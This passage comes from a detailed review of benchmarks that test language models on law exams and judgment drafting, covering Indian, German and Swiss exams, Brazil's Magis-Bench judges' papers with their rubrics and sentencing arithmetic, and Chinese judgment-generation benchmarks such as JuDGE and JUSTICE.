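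| Indian Advocate-on-Record, three papers (Juvekar and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 202.8, average of five markers | 228.4, top scorer | Five advocates | The same five |

The models score above the human candidates when a grader model marks them and below when people do, but the human candidates also differ between comparisons. The Indian comparison used the best candidate of the year. The Greek comparison is the weakest of the three because the models and the human candidates had different markers. Two Greek lawyers marked five models on the 2024 papers, and all five scored below the average candidate. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 7.55. Newer models have since surpassed every model in the table.

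The German participants had two hours for each case and could use legal databases and the internet. On some cases, assigned at random, they could also use any language model. Solutions written with that help averaged 65.7 points, far better than the 50.0 for unaided solutions but no better than the strongest models working alone. The students' results on the Zurich examinations were not available, so Fan and colleagues measured human performance in a separate experiment.

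Juvekar and colleagues also ran models on 6,218 multiple-choice questions from university entrance tests and the examinations for Delhi judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the average top scorer on all four examinations. On the written papers, it matched the top scorer in professional ethics, with an average of 72.0 against 72.4, but was 13 points behind in practice and procedure. Juvekar and colleagues call the paper on leading cases a statistical tie, but their own marks do not support this. One advocate gave both scripts 73, and the other four put the model 12 to 18 points behind.

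### Missing authorities and unapplied rules

Every study that analyses errors reports problems with legal authorities. In Zurich, models cited laws and decisions that do not exist, or paraphrased real provisions wrongly. In India, they left out controlling precedents, such as *Rupa Ashok Hurra v. Ashok Hurra* in an answer on curative petitions, which are last requests to the Supreme Court to reconsider its judgment. The weaker German solutions, mostly from open models, had the right form but argued from the wrong provisions. Supplying the statutes should stop a model from inventing articles, but the model still has to pick the right one, as the Greek scores show.

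The number of points lost for such an error depends on the marking scheme. Legal authorities account for 16% of the points in the Brazilian question about Janaína's father and a third of the score in *GreekBarBench*.

Models also state a rule and then fail to apply it. The Indian markers complained of answers that cited the famous case *Maneka Gandhi v. Union of India* without showing its relevance to the question. This was the typical failure of the strongest models in the German benchmark, which wrote more than 2,000 words and still got at most half marks for *Subsumtion* and for the depth of their treatment of the main problems. Such a solution might spend a page defining ordinary wear and then declare that Lima's walls meet the definition, without mentioning the five years.

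An answer to one Zurich question can sound competent but miss the point. A and B, both domiciled in Switzerland, sign a contract with C, who is domiciled in France. Under the contract, disputes go either to "arbitration in Switzerland" or to the French courts. B wants to start arbitration against A. Does the Swiss Private International Law Act determine whether the arbitration clause is valid?

The professor's answer starts with Article 176, which says that the Act's chapter on arbitration applies only if the tribunal has its seat in Switzerland and at least one party is domiciled elsewhere. The arbitration clause names a country but no town, which may make it invalid on the majority view. For domicile, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court looks at the parties to the proceedings, here A and B, and both are Swiss. So the Act does not apply, although the professor notes that the court's reading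 is disputed.

The model cited Article 193, assumed that the Act applied, and explained that Swiss law governs the clause because the arbitration would take place in Switzerland. It answered the related question of which law governs the clause and skipped both conditions that the professor was testing. The answer received a score of 0.2. Fan and colleagues report that many errors have this cause.

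In the German benchmark, wrong provisions and shallow application seldom occurred together. Nagl and colleagues flagged about 1,800 solutions to the published cases for at least one of these faults, but only 119 for both. If stronger models keep getting the provisions right, marking will have to concentrate on application, which some marking guides reward more than others. A candidate can earn every point on the Brazilian question by stating rules, because the facts plainly fit them, whereas a German solution earns separate points for fitting the facts to the rule. This may be one reason why the best models got nine tenths of the points in Brazil and only about six tenths on the published German cases, though the examinations differ in many other ways.

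The models' answers can also be too long. The Indian markers described some passages as "slop" because they paraphrased basic principles already assumed in the question or speculated about other scenarios, which human candidates have too little time and space to do. Brazilian candidates may write at most 150 lines for the document and 30 for each question. Pires and colleagues did not impose these limits on the models, and they suspect that doing so would have made the answers less wordy.

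The Indian markers also objected to the form of the answers. Some opened with phrases such as "As an aspiring Advocate on Record", although the prompt had ruled out such commentary, and many ran to long general paragraphs where the examination expects short numbered points. The comparison covers three of the four papers because Juvekar and colleagues left out the drafting paper after a trial in which an examiner judged Gemini 2.5 Pro's draft "not evaluable". Supreme Court documents follow strict templates for the title of the case, the list of parties, the requests and the supporting affidavits, and the draft broke them throughout. Juvekar and colleagues attribute this to the lack of template software, which is plausible, but the trial involved only one model and one examiner.

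## Brazilian examinations for judges: Magis-Bench

In Brazil's examinations for new judges, candidates draft two judgments, one civil and one criminal. Juvekar and colleagues left out this kind of exam paper in India. *Magis-Bench* gives language models the same tasks as the Brazilian candidates.

### How Brazil selects judges

Brazilian courts recruit first-instance judges through their own public competitions. TRF3 (2024), the regional federal court for São Paulo and Mato Grosso do Sul, advertised 19 posts that October at a salary of 35,845 reais a month. Applicants needed a certificate from the ENAM, a national qualifying examination for judges. The first stage of the competition was a multiple-choice test, which the court would skip if 500 or fewer people registered.

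Laitz and colleagues describe a written second stage with one paper of discursive questions and two in which the candidate drafts a judgment. TRF3 allowed four hours for the criminal judgment, including time to copy out the final text. TRF2, the regional federal court for Rio de Janeiro and Espírito Santo, told candidates to support every discursive answer with legislation or with the prevailing case law and scholarship. They could bring the text of the statutes but could not write notes in it. Pires and colleagues do not mention giving the models the statutes.

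Many courts hire an examining body to set the papers, but TRF2's own commission ran every stage after the multiple-choice test, according to the notice that opened its competition, *Edital de abertura para realização de concurso público de provas e títulos* (2024). Whoever sets the papers also writes a rubric, called an *espelho* ("mirror") in Brazil, which the courts publish.

### What the benchmark contains

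For *Magis-Bench*, Pires and colleagues chose eight competitions held since 2023 that included both kinds of written task and had published their questions and rubrics. Three were from federal courts (TRF1, TRF2 and TRF3) and five from the state courts of Mato Grosso do Sul, Pernambuco, Goiás, Amazonas and Sergipe. FGV, the foundation whose rubrics *OAB-Bench* also uses, organised seven, and TRF2's commission organised the other.

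The eight competitions supply 74 questions, from six at TRF1 to 14 at TRF2. Sixteen are drafting tasks, a civil and a criminal judgment from each competition. The other 58 are discursive questions, many with several parts, for a total of 108 parts. The model answers the parts in order, with access to its earlier answers, as a candidate would have.

The rubric for a discursive question can have many small items. The first question in the exam for TJPE, Pernambuco's state court, has eight. One is worth up to 0.30 points, for explaining what it means to interpret a statute in conformity with the constitution. The candidate should write that when a text has several possible meanings, the judge chooses one that the constitution allows, and if it allows more than one, the one that makes the constitution most effective. Examiners can give partial credit of 0.10 or 0.20 points.

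Four models grade every answer from 0 to 10: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.5. Each receives the question, the official rubric and the answer, without the name of the model that wrote it, and returns a mark with a short justification. Grading one tested model costs $4.43 to $5.91 per grader, or about $20 for all four, which is less than half of what Pires's group paid to have o1 mark a model on the bar examination.

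A model's overall score is the average over all 74 questions. Only 22% of these are judgments, although candidates for the bench draft judgments in two of the three papers. A model that improved by a full point on every judgment would raise its overall score by only 0.22. The overall score therefore mainly measures how well a model answers discursive questions.

### A tax dispute with five objections

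The civil judgment that Pires and colleagues print as an example comes from TRF2. In the full exam paper, TRF2's *Prova prática de sentença cível*, a retail company called XYZ Comércio owed 200,000 reais for 2016 in a payroll levy that funds SENAC, the national apprenticeship service for commerce. In April 2017 the federal government began enforcement proceedings. The company did not pay, the government found nothing to seize, and the judge suspended the proceedings for a year. Five years and nine months after the government received notice of the suspension, it found enough property to cover the debt, and the court seized it at once. The company then filed five objections, which the candidate must decide. The candidate may leave out the report.

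The shortened version in the *Magis-Bench* paper omits the suspension and the five years and nine months, both of which are needed to decide the third objection. The points come from the official rubric, TRF2's *Espelho de correção*.

| Issue | The company's objection | What the judgment should hold | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | The levy benefits a private body, so a federal court cannot hear the case | The federal government is the claimant, which is enough | 1.0 |
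| Standing | SENAC should collect the levy, not the government | A law of 2007 gave the task to the government | 1.5 |
| Time limit | More than five years passed before the seizure, and no judge ordered the file archived | The five years start only after the year of suspension, so six had to pass; the missing order makes no difference | 2.0 |
| Constitution | Since an amendment of 2001, such levies cannot fall on payroll | The constitution still allows them | 2.0 |
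| Cap | The levy applies only up to 20 minimum wages | No cap applied in 2016 | 2.0 |
| Operative part | | Dismisses the objections, with no court costs and no separate lawyers' fees | 1.5 |

A seventh item only deducts points, 0.1 for each clear mistake in Portuguese and at least 0.2 for each structural error, such as discussing the time limit after discussing whether the amount is right.

A draft that leaves out an objection loses the points for that item, between 1 and 2 out of 10. This penalty is small for some omissions. A draft that correctly dismisses the company's objections but never mentions the time limit could still earn 8 points, even though it would count as unreasoned, like the draft in the Lima case that ignored the time limit.

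A draft can lose far more points by getting the time limit wrong than by ignoring it. Suppose a draft counts five years instead of six and cancels the debt, losing the 2 points for that item. If it then stops, as a judge who believed the debt had expired might well do, it also loses the 4 points for the constitution and the cap. The examiners still mark the operative part against the candidate's own reasoning, so the draft can earn all 1.5 points there, but at most 4 in total. Like a German examiner, TRF2 thus does not penalise follow-on errors in the operative part, but it does withhold points for issues that the error made irrelevant.

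A candidate can avoid most of this damage by deciding the two remaining objections anyway, in case a higher court disagrees about the time limit. That draft could earn 8 points even though it wrongly cancels a debt of 200,000 reais, the same mark as the draft that reached the right order without mentioning the time limit. The government would much prefer the draft with the right order, though a teacher might well prefer the other.

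Legal authorities matter less here than in the bar examination. The examiners set aside 0.50 points in all for citing articles or precedents, or 5% of the total, compared with 16% in the bar question about Janaína's father. Candidates need not remember a precedent's number, only that the higher court has taken a position. But the examiners expect them to cite the article on the time limit by number, and the full point for jurisdiction depends on one article of the constitution.

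For most items, examiners award a partial explanation points in proportion to how close it comes to the model answer, and subtract points for errors. A candidate who confuses jurisdiction with standing, or discusses them in the wrong order, can still earn half a point for jurisdiction, but only by stating clearly that the article of the constitution is enough. Two people could easily disagree about such a mark, and a grader model must make many such decisions to produce a single score.

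Other boards reward things that are even harder to put in a checklist. In the civil paper in TRF1's *Espelho de correção*, the candidate must decide eight questions, and the examiners give one point for taking them in a logical order, listing three acceptable orders. They give another half point for not mentioning the claimant's request for interim relief, because the court had already refused it and nobody had appealed. Examiners can write an item against an unwanted passage if they foresee it.

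### Setting a penalty in three steps

When a Brazilian judge convicts someone, the judgment must show how the judge arrived at the penalty. Article 68 of the Penal Code prescribes a three-step calculation, which Brazilian lawyers call *dosimetria*. TJMG, the state court of Minas Gerais, goes through these steps in its model answer to a question about a robbery. First, the judge sets a base penalty after weighing the eight circumstances in Article 59, which include the offender's culpability, criminal record and motives, as well as the consequences of the crime. Next, the judge considers aggravating and mitigating circumstances, such as a previous conviction or a confession. Last, the judge applies any grounds for increase or reduction that the law provides, such as the increase for drug trafficking across a border. TJMG adds that candidates need not arrive at a preset penalty, because the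 calculation always leaves the judge some discretion.

In TRF3's criminal paper, for example, police stop a truck near the border with Paraguay and find 500 kilograms of cocaine under a false floor. Under the official rubric, TRF3's *Prova de sentença criminal da 2ª fase*, the judge should raise the driver Galiano's base penalty in the first sentencing step for the type and amount of the drug, the false floor, the hired scout who drove with him, and an old conviction. In the second step, the judge should count a more recent conviction as repeat offending. In the third, the judge should add the increase for cross-border trafficking and refuse the reduction meant for minor traffickers.

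A judge may count each fact only once when setting a sentence. In TRF2's criminal paper, José leads a drug gang. The judge may treat his leadership as a sign of greater culpability in the first step or as an aggravating circumstance in the second, but doing both would punish him twice for the same thing.

Suppose that a crime carries four to eight years in prison. TRF2's *Espelho da correção*, the rubric for that court's criminal paper, recommends adding one eighth of the difference between the minimum and the maximum for each adverse circumstance, which here is six months. One adverse circumstance therefore gives a base penalty of 54 months. Suppose also that the judge adds one sixth for a previous conviction and that the law adds one third because the offender had an accomplice. The second step then gives 63 months and the third 84, or seven years.

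A draft that skips the second step arrives at 72 months, a year less than the correct term. The missing step adds only nine months, but the third step multiplies the result of the second. The table shows how two ways of marking treat this draft and a draft that states the correct term without any calculation.

| Draft | Months after each step | Marked on the final term only | Marked with one point per step |
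|---|---|---|---|
| Takes all three steps | 54, 63, 84 | Right | 3 of 3 |
| Skips the second step | 54, 72 | Wrong | 2 of 3, or 1 of 3 |
| Gives no calculation | 84 | Right | 0 of 3 |

If only the final term counts, the draft with one omission fails and the draft with no reasoning passes. A metric that gives credit for near misses, like the one in *LawBench*, would give the answer of 72 months partial credit, but it would give the same credit to a draft that had guessed 72. Marking each step separates these cases, though it needs a rule for follow-on errors. The second draft correctly added one third, but to the wrong number, so it gets 2 points if the examiner checks the method in the third step and 1 point if the examiner checks the result.

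Reversing the last two steps makes no difference here, since 54 months plus one sixth plus one third is also 84. The order matters when the second step lowers the penalty, because a mitigating circumstance may not take the term below the legal minimum, as TRF3 reminds its candidates. Suppose that another offender in the invented case has no adverse circumstances, so that the base penalty is the minimum of 48 months, and that a confession reduces the penalty by one sixth. In the right order, the confession changes nothing, and the increase of one third gives 64 months. If the increase is applied first, the confession then reduces the 64 months to a little over 53.

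### How the boards mark penalties

None of the three federal boards gives a correct prison term in months. TRF3's rubric includes a template for the operative part that leaves the prison terms blank, marked "[quantidade final]" ("final amount"). The examiners mark how the candidate reached the term, so a metric that compares final terms would have no reference answer.

At TRF1, the penalty section is worth up to 3 of the 10 points. A draft that omits any of the listed topics gets at most 2 points for the section, and one that sets penalties without following the three steps gets none. The draft with 72 months would probably get 2 points because it follows a method, and the one that only states 84 months would get none.

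The other two boards give the calculation less weight. At TRF3 it is worth 0.70 points for each of the two defendants whom the candidate should convict, and those points also cover matters such as the defendant's initial prison regime. TRF2 gives 2 points for the penalties of four defendants, who committed eight crimes in total. If the examiners spread the points evenly, each crime is worth 0.25. A candidate who skips one step for one crime then loses less than a tenth of a point, although the error could keep a defendant in prison for an extra year.

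At TRF2, the examiners took one to two points from candidates who forgot to calculate the penalty of one or more defendants. They gave zero for the whole paper if a judgment contained no calculation at all, or no operative part. This rule comes after the items in the rubric, under a separate heading, so a grader that only added up the items could give up to 8 points to a judgment with no penalties. *Magis-Bench* gives its graders the official rubrics, but Pires and colleagues do not report whether the graders apply such rules.

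One wrong decision near the start can also greatly lower a criminal judgment's score. In TRF1's exam paper, the defence argues that the federal court in Feira de Santana lacks jurisdiction. A draft that agrees, and so decides nothing else, earns no points for its treatment of the arguments, the penalties, the classification of the crimes or the conclusion. It can still earn 1.5 points for its command of legal concepts and 0.5 for its Portuguese.

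The examiners accept more than one result on some issues. In the TRF3 case, the scout, Macrino, said he thought the truck contained electronic cigarettes, and the expected result is a conviction for smuggling. A candidate may convict him of drug trafficking instead, but only with strong reasons, including the argument that he deliberately avoided finding out what was in the truck. In TRF2's paper, a candidate may either pardon Rogério, the gang member who recorded the others for the prosecutors, or convict him and give him the largest reduction the law allows. These alternatives allow for several correct judgments in the same case, at least where the board has thought of them. The grader still has to decide whether a candidate's reasons are strong enough.

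Some points have little to do with law. TRF3 gives 2 points for exposition, 0.70 for language and 0.30 for handwriting, almost a third of the total. A model's answer has no handwriting, and Pires and colleagues do not explain how their graders treat that item. Exposition covers the logic and solidity of the arguments, word choice and sentence structure, so it is partly a test of legal reasoning. It is also the item on which a fluent model could most easily score higher than its legal analysis justifies.

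### The scores of 23 models

Pires and colleagues published the following average scores in 2026. Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

| Score out of 10 | Models |
|---|---|
| 6 to 7 | Gemini 3 Pro (preview) 6.97, Gemini 3 Flash (preview) 6.67, Claude Opus 4.5 6.46, GPT-5.1 6.23, Gemini 2.5 Pro 6.18 |
| 5 to 6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 5.55, GPT-4.1 5.20, Sabiá-4 5.03 |
| 4 to 5 | Sabiá-3.1 4.41, DeepSeek-V3.2 4.34, Kimi-K2.5 4.17, Kimi-K2-Thinking 4.14, GPT-5-mini 4.08, Sabiazinho-4 4.06, Qwen3-235B-Thinking 4.00 |
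| 3 to 4 | Qwen3-235B-Instruct 3.84, GPT-4.1-mini 3.84, Sabiazinho-3 3.14 |
| Below 3 | Qwen3-30B-Instruct 2.91, Qwen2.5-72B 2.62, Qwen3-30B-Thinking 2.35, Qwen2.5-14B 2.04, Qwen3-8B 1.82 |

Magis-Bench clearly separates strong models from weak ones, and it was far from saturated. GPT-5.2 scored almost 10 when Pires and colleagues showed it the rubrics in advance, so the points models missed were attainable. The best open model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored more than 2.5 points below the leader.

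Small differences between models mean much less. Pires and colleagues estimated how much each average depends on the choice of competitions by recalculating it 10,000 times from random selections of the eight results. For Gemini 3 Pro, 95% of the averages fell between 6.34 and 7.56, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in sixth place, between 4.89 and 6.16. The ranges of the top five models overlap, so their order could change with a different set of exam papers.

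Pires and colleagues also conclude that the top five models are clearly separated from those below them. That is true of Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, in fifth place, averaged 6.18, only 0.02 above the upper end of Sonnet's range, so the two models' ranges almost certainly overlap. Comparing their scores on each of the eight competitions would be a better test, since both answered the same questions.

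Laitz and colleagues had already reported *Magis-Bench* scores in February 2026. Ten models appear in both papers, and nine scored higher in the earlier one, by up to 0.8 points. Gemini 3 Pro got 7.79 at a low reasoning setting and 7.48 at a high one. GPT-5.2, which is not among the 23 models, got 6.99 at a high setting and 6.66 without extended reasoning. The table above leaves out GPT-5.2 because Laitz and colleagues do not name their graders. The 0.8-point difference for the same model is also a reason not to compare scores from different papers, even on the same benchmark.

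More reasoning did not reliably improve scores, although it did on the Korean bar examination. It raised GPT-5.2's score by 0.33 and lowered Gemini 3 Pro's by 0.31. Among the open models, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B did slightly better than the ordinary one, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B did clearly worse.

The examinations for judges were harder for the models than the bar examination. Laitz and colleagues tested 15 models or settings on both, and every one scored lower on *Magis-Bench*, by between 1.3 and 2.5 points. Sabiá-4, for example, scored 7.49 on the bar examination and 5.08 on *Magis-Bench*. Some of the difference may come from the marking, since the benchmarks use different rubrics. Specialisation cannot explain the difference, because the models were tested on the bar papers in all seven areas.

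### What the makers admit

Pires and colleagues used only language models to grade the answers. The four graders ranked the tested models in almost the same order, but Pires and colleagues warn that graders can agree and still be wrong, for example by rewarding length or formal language or by missing a subtle error of law. The researchers suggest having human examiners mark a sample of the answers, which would also show whether a 7 from the graders matches a 7 by the board's standards.

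The rubrics have their own bias, because they reflect one examining board's expectations. At TRF1, for instance, examiners also had to accept an argument based on that court's case law on when a tax case should move to another court. A judge elsewhere in Brazil might decide the point differently. Pires and colleagues propose adding other sources and kinds of task.

Pires and colleagues cannot rule out contamination either. However, several of the examinations took place after most of the models' training cutoffs, and the courts publish the rubrics separately from the questions, so a model is less likely to have been trained on the two together. Recent examinations can also put older models at a disadvantage. TRF2's criminal rubric, for example, cites a decision of 27 November 2024, which cannot be in the training data of a model trained before that date.

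Pires and colleagues give no scores for human candidates, so we cannot tell whether the best model, which scored 6.97, would have beaten the people who sat the same papers. The candidates also worked under different conditions. TRF2's examiners described the criminal paper as a test of speed, with very little time for a long case, and several candidates left out the penalty of at least one defendant.

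## Drafted judgments compared with judgments that courts issued

A court's judgment states the charge, the articles of law, the reasons and, unlike the official rubrics for the Brazilian criminal papers, a prison term in months. Researchers can therefore compare a model's draft with it item by item. Most work of this kind uses Chinese cases, because Chinese courts have published millions of judgments in a fairly uniform format on one official website.

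### How JuDGE works

For JuDGE, Su and colleagues drew criminal cases from a database of about six million. Two law students read each of 2,574 judgments and checked, among other things, whether the reasoning was correct and the penalty reasonable. Su and colleagues kept the 2,505 that both students approved and split them into 2,004 for training models and 501 for testing them. The model receives the section of a judgment that states the facts as the court found them, which averages 652 Chinese characters, and must write the whole document, which averages 1,742.

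A program then uses the courts' stock phrases to divide the draft into sections, and extracts the charges, the prison term, the fine and the articles cited. It makes four comparisons with the reference judgment. For the charges and for the articles of the Criminal Law, the score is F1. For the wording of the reasoning and the result, there are two similarity scores, BERTScore and METEOR, which matches words and gives some credit for paraphrase. The prison term and the fine each get a penalty score:

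score = 1 − |predicted − true| / max(predicted, true)

In the fraud case that Su and colleagues print, the court sentenced the defendant to 14 months in prison and a fine of 20,000 yuan, citing Articles 266, 52, 53 and 67. Suppose a draft also convicts the defendant of fraud, but imposes 18 months and 15,000 yuan, and cites Article 64 instead of Article 53. It gets full marks for the charge. The prison term scores 1 − 4/18, or 0.78, and the fine scores 1 − 5,000/20,000, or 0.75. Three of the draft's four articles match three of the court's four, so its F1 for statutes is 0.75.

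The penalty score is the smaller number divided by the larger. If the court imposed 14 months, a draft with 10 months would score 0.71 and a draft with 18 months would score 0.78, so the formula is harder on a draft that is too lenient than on one that is too harsh by the same number of months. A program can also score well above zero while ignoring the facts. If courts imposed 6, 12 and 24 months equally often, a program that always answered "12 months" would score 0.5, 1 and 0.5, an average of 0.67. Su and colleagues do not report what such a program would score on their cases, which makes their results for prison terms hard to interpret.

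### What small models achieved

Su and colleagues tested six models with three to seven billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Small models are worth testing because court files are confidential, as Wu and colleagues point out, and a court may therefore have to run the model on its own computers.

The table shows the scores for two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a general Chinese model from 2024, and for LexiLaw-6B, a legal one. The base version only continues a text, while the chat version was trained to follow instructions. Fine-tuning means further training, here on the 2,004 training cases. With retrieval, a search program also adds to the model's input the ten articles of law and the two earlier judgments that seem most relevant.

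| Model and method (2025) | Prison term | Fine | Charges | Statutes | METEOR, reasoning | METEOR, result | BERTScore, result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat, instructions only | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Qwen chat, fine-tuned | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Qwen chat, fine-tuned with retrieval | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
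| Qwen base, fine-tuned | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| LexiLaw, fine-tuned | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The models nearly always named the right charge, but their penalties were much less accurate. In the fraud case, a score of 0.68 for prison terms would correspond to a prediction of nine and a half months or almost 21 months. The score does not mean that 68% of the prison terms were right.

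Fine-tuning on two thousand judgments raised the chat model's METEOR score for the result section from 0.42 to 0.72 and its score for statutes from 0.62 to 0.77, but its score for the prison term did not change. The model apparently learned how courts write and which articles they cite, but not how long their prison terms are.

### Similar wording and correct law

The systems rank differently on text similarity than on legal correctness. The fine-tuned base version of Qwen had higher METEOR scores than the chat version with retrieval, for both the reasoning and the result. But the chat version did better on the prison term, the fine and the statutes, and the two were almost level on charges. LexiLaw had the second-highest METEOR score for reasoning among the 18 combinations of model and method that Su and colleagues tried, but the worst scores of all the fine-tuned systems for prison terms,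 fines and statutes.

The two similarity measures also rank the models differently on the result section, where the base version scores 0.03 higher on METEOR but 0.09 lower on BERTScore. A developer who chose a model by METEOR would get drafts that sound more like the court's but contain worse penalties. Su and colleagues reasonably describe both measures as a practical substitute where no legal annotations exist, but the measures are poor grounds for choosing between closely matched systems.

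### The limits of a single reference judgment

Wu and colleagues print a second case, a theft. In 2016 An Mou and an accomplice pried open the door of a home in Shanghai and stole gold and silver jewellery. Police arrested him two years later, and his family helped him return 3,000 yuan. The court sentenced him to six months and fined him 2,000 yuan. A fine-tuned model with retrieval drafted a judgment with a sentence of ten months and a fine of 3,000 yuan, which scores 0.60 for the length of the sentence and 0.67 for the fine.

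In both cases, the input reveals the charge. The facts of the fraud case say that the defendant "defrauded" the victim, and the facts of the theft case describe a burglary and the stealing of jewellery. The court wrote these passages after deciding what happened. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) points out that judges usually settle the facts only when they reach judgment, so nobody could use them to forecast a case. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), which studies decisions of UK employment tribunals, adds that a judge may select and present the facts in light of the outcome. This is a smaller problem for a drafting tool than for a forecasting tool, since a judge who has decided the facts could reasonably give them to a model and ask for a draft. But it makes a charge score of 0.96 weaker evidence of legal skill than it looks.

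The input also leaves out some of the facts that the penalty depends on, so no model can reliably work out the penalty from it. The court gave An Mou a lighter penalty partly because he had confessed, but the facts as Wu and colleagues print them do not mention a confession. The model's draft still stated that he had confessed truthfully. This happened to be right, presumably because confessions are so common in Chinese judgments, and the invented statement would have raised the draft's similarity scores. The same statement would be false for a defendant who had not confessed.

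Scoring a draft against the court's judgment also treats the court's decision as the only right one. Six months was not the only lawful penalty for An Mou, and the law students who checked the judgments confirmed that the courts' penalties were reasonable, but not that other penalties would have been unreasonable. According to *Silicon Formalism* (2026), it is often unclear what the legally correct outcome of a real case is, let alone whether the judge reached it. One remedy is to check whether the predicted term falls within the same statutory range as the court's. *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025) counts such a term as a "hit" and reports the size of the error separately. For fraud involving a large amount, the range runs up to three years, so a draft that gave the fraud defendant 36 months instead of 14 would be a hit, although its JuDGE score would be 0.39.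 Reporting both hits and the size of the error is better than reporting only one of them.

Su and colleagues set any field that their program cannot extract from a draft to empty or zero, whatever the draft's legal merits, because they consider the correct format a basic requirement of a judgment. Their extraction rules handle over 99% of standard judgments, so this is fair to a model that has learned the format, but it can hide the reason for a failure. Without fine-tuning, LexiLaw scored 0.62 for charges and 0.04 for prison terms. The scoring formula for prison terms gives some credit for almost any number, so LexiLaw must usually have given no term that the program could find. The model may have lacked the legal knowledge to give a term, or it may have put the term in the wrong place.

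Finally, JuDGE is limited to easier cases. Su and colleagues excluded cases with facts longer than 1,000 characters or judgments longer than 3,000. They also required a charge and a prison term, which rules out acquittals, so JuDGE does not test whether a model can decide if a defendant is guilty.

### Deciding before writing

JUSTICE, which Wu and colleagues tested on JuDGE in February 2026, first searches for relevant articles of law and the most similar earlier case. One model then predicts the charge, the articles, the prison term and the fine, and a second model writes a judgment based on that prediction. For An Mou, the first model predicted a prison term of seven months, which scores 0.86, and a fine of 2,000 yuan, which scores 1. A judge could correct the prediction before the second model writes the judgment.

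With Qwen2.5-7B as the underlying model, JUSTICE scored 0.71 for prison terms, 0.60 for fines, 0.97 for charges and 0.79 for statutes. These are modest gains over the best competing system, a fine-tuned model with retrieval, which scored 0.68, 0.56, 0.96 and 0.78. When Wu and colleagues removed the prediction step from JUSTICE, the prison score fell to 0.55, but when they also removed the retrieved material, it was 0.68. Giving the writing model an earlier judgment without a predicted decision for the current case therefore made its prison terms much less accurate, perhaps because it copied the earlier defendant's term.

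Wu and colleagues also tested the systems on 500 cases from a different collection, with shorter descriptions of the facts. JUSTICE's score for charges fell from 0.97 on JuDGE to 0.90 on these cases, and its prison score fell from 0.71 to 0.65. The same Qwen model with ordinary fine-tuning fell from 0.95 to 0.80 on charges. A model that names the charge almost perfectly on JuDGE can therefore make more mistakes on other cases.

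Another approach is to train a model directly on the scores. Su, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Judgment Document Generation via Agentic Legal Information Collection and Rubric-Guided Optimization*, trained two small Qwen models this way. The reward for each draft depended 60% on how well it matched the court's charges, articles and penalties, 30% on BERTScore, and 10% on the length and variety of the model's private reasoning. The better model, Qwen3-4B, scored 0.74 on statutes, compared with 0.68 with fine-tuning and retrieval. Its score for prison terms reached only 0.66, even though the reward included the same formula that JuDGE uses.

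Scores from different papers may not be comparable, even for the same model and method. For Qwen2.5-3B with fine-tuning and retrieval, the later paper reports 0.58 for prison terms and 0.59 for statutes, while the original JuDGE paper reports 0.65 and 0.74. The later paper used a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small part of the model, which may account for some of the difference.

### Why prison terms are hard to predict

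Research on predicting only the prison term helps to explain these scores. In September 2021 a man named Deng defrauded a victim in Hunan of 50,000 yuan by pretending to own timber. He confessed, repaid the money and obtained the victim's forgiveness, and the court sentenced him to three years. The defendant in the Beijing fraud case took 81,000 yuan and got 14 months. Both courts applied Article 266, which sets up to three years for a "large" amount and three to ten years for a "huge" one but doesn't define either word. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the thresholds are scattered across provincial guidelines and other documents, and that 50,000 yuan counts as huge in Hunan. A model that has memorized the Criminal Law can therefore still predict a term that is wrong by years.

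The other difficulty is discretion. A judge has to assess factors such as the defendant's state of mind and decide how many months each should add to or take off the sentence. The judgments in the Beijing and Shanghai cases list the mitigating facts and then state the term, without the kind of three-step calculation that Brazilian judges must show. Comparing a draft with such a judgment can check the final term but not how the drafter should have reached it.

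Chen and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model to search statutes, legal books, 10.7 million earlier judgments and 200 local sentencing guidelines as it reasoned. They rewarded it for the right answer and for identifying the factors that affect the penalty. The model predicts a term in months, which they convert to one of ten intervals, such as six to nine months. They tested it on cases from CAIL2018, the large Chinese collection, and a newer set called CJO22.

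| System | Right interval, CAIL2018 | Right interval, CJO22 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to search and reason | 46.2% | 44.3% |
| Word-count classifier | 42.1% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 41.8% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, instructions only | 38.1% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, instructions only | 11.4% | 15.1% |

The decades-old technique in the second row, which only weighs which words occur in the facts, scored higher on CAIL2018 than a language model with 235 billion parameters. On CJO22 it scored about four points lower than the same model, which suggests that it had learned patterns specific to CAIL2018. Even the best system was wrong more than half the time, although Chen and colleagues had made the task easier by removing life terms, death penalties and every case with more than one charge. Its average F1 over the ten intervals was 29% on CAIL2018, so it did much worse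 on the rarer terms than on the common ones.

Scoring by intervals is also crude. If the court imposed eight months and the model predicted ten, the answer counts as wrong, though JuDGE would give it 0.80. If the court imposed 11 years and the model predicted 20, the answer counts as right because both fall in the top interval. *JPO* (2026), another system trained by reward, avoids exact matching for this reason.

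Two other studies suggest what might improve predictions of penalties. *Judicial Sentencing Prediction Based on Hybrid Models and Two-Stage Learning Algorithms* (2025) builds the arithmetic of the sentencing guidelines into the model and uses a neural network to learn the rest. It reports better predictions than related methods for one crime, intentional injury. In *LegalChainReasoner* (2025), models that wrote the court's reasoning along with the penalty generally did better than models that predicted only the penalty. Simply adding the text of the statutes made one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, less accurate. Similarly, supplying the article did not help most models on *LawBench*.

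### Larger models on three kinds of case

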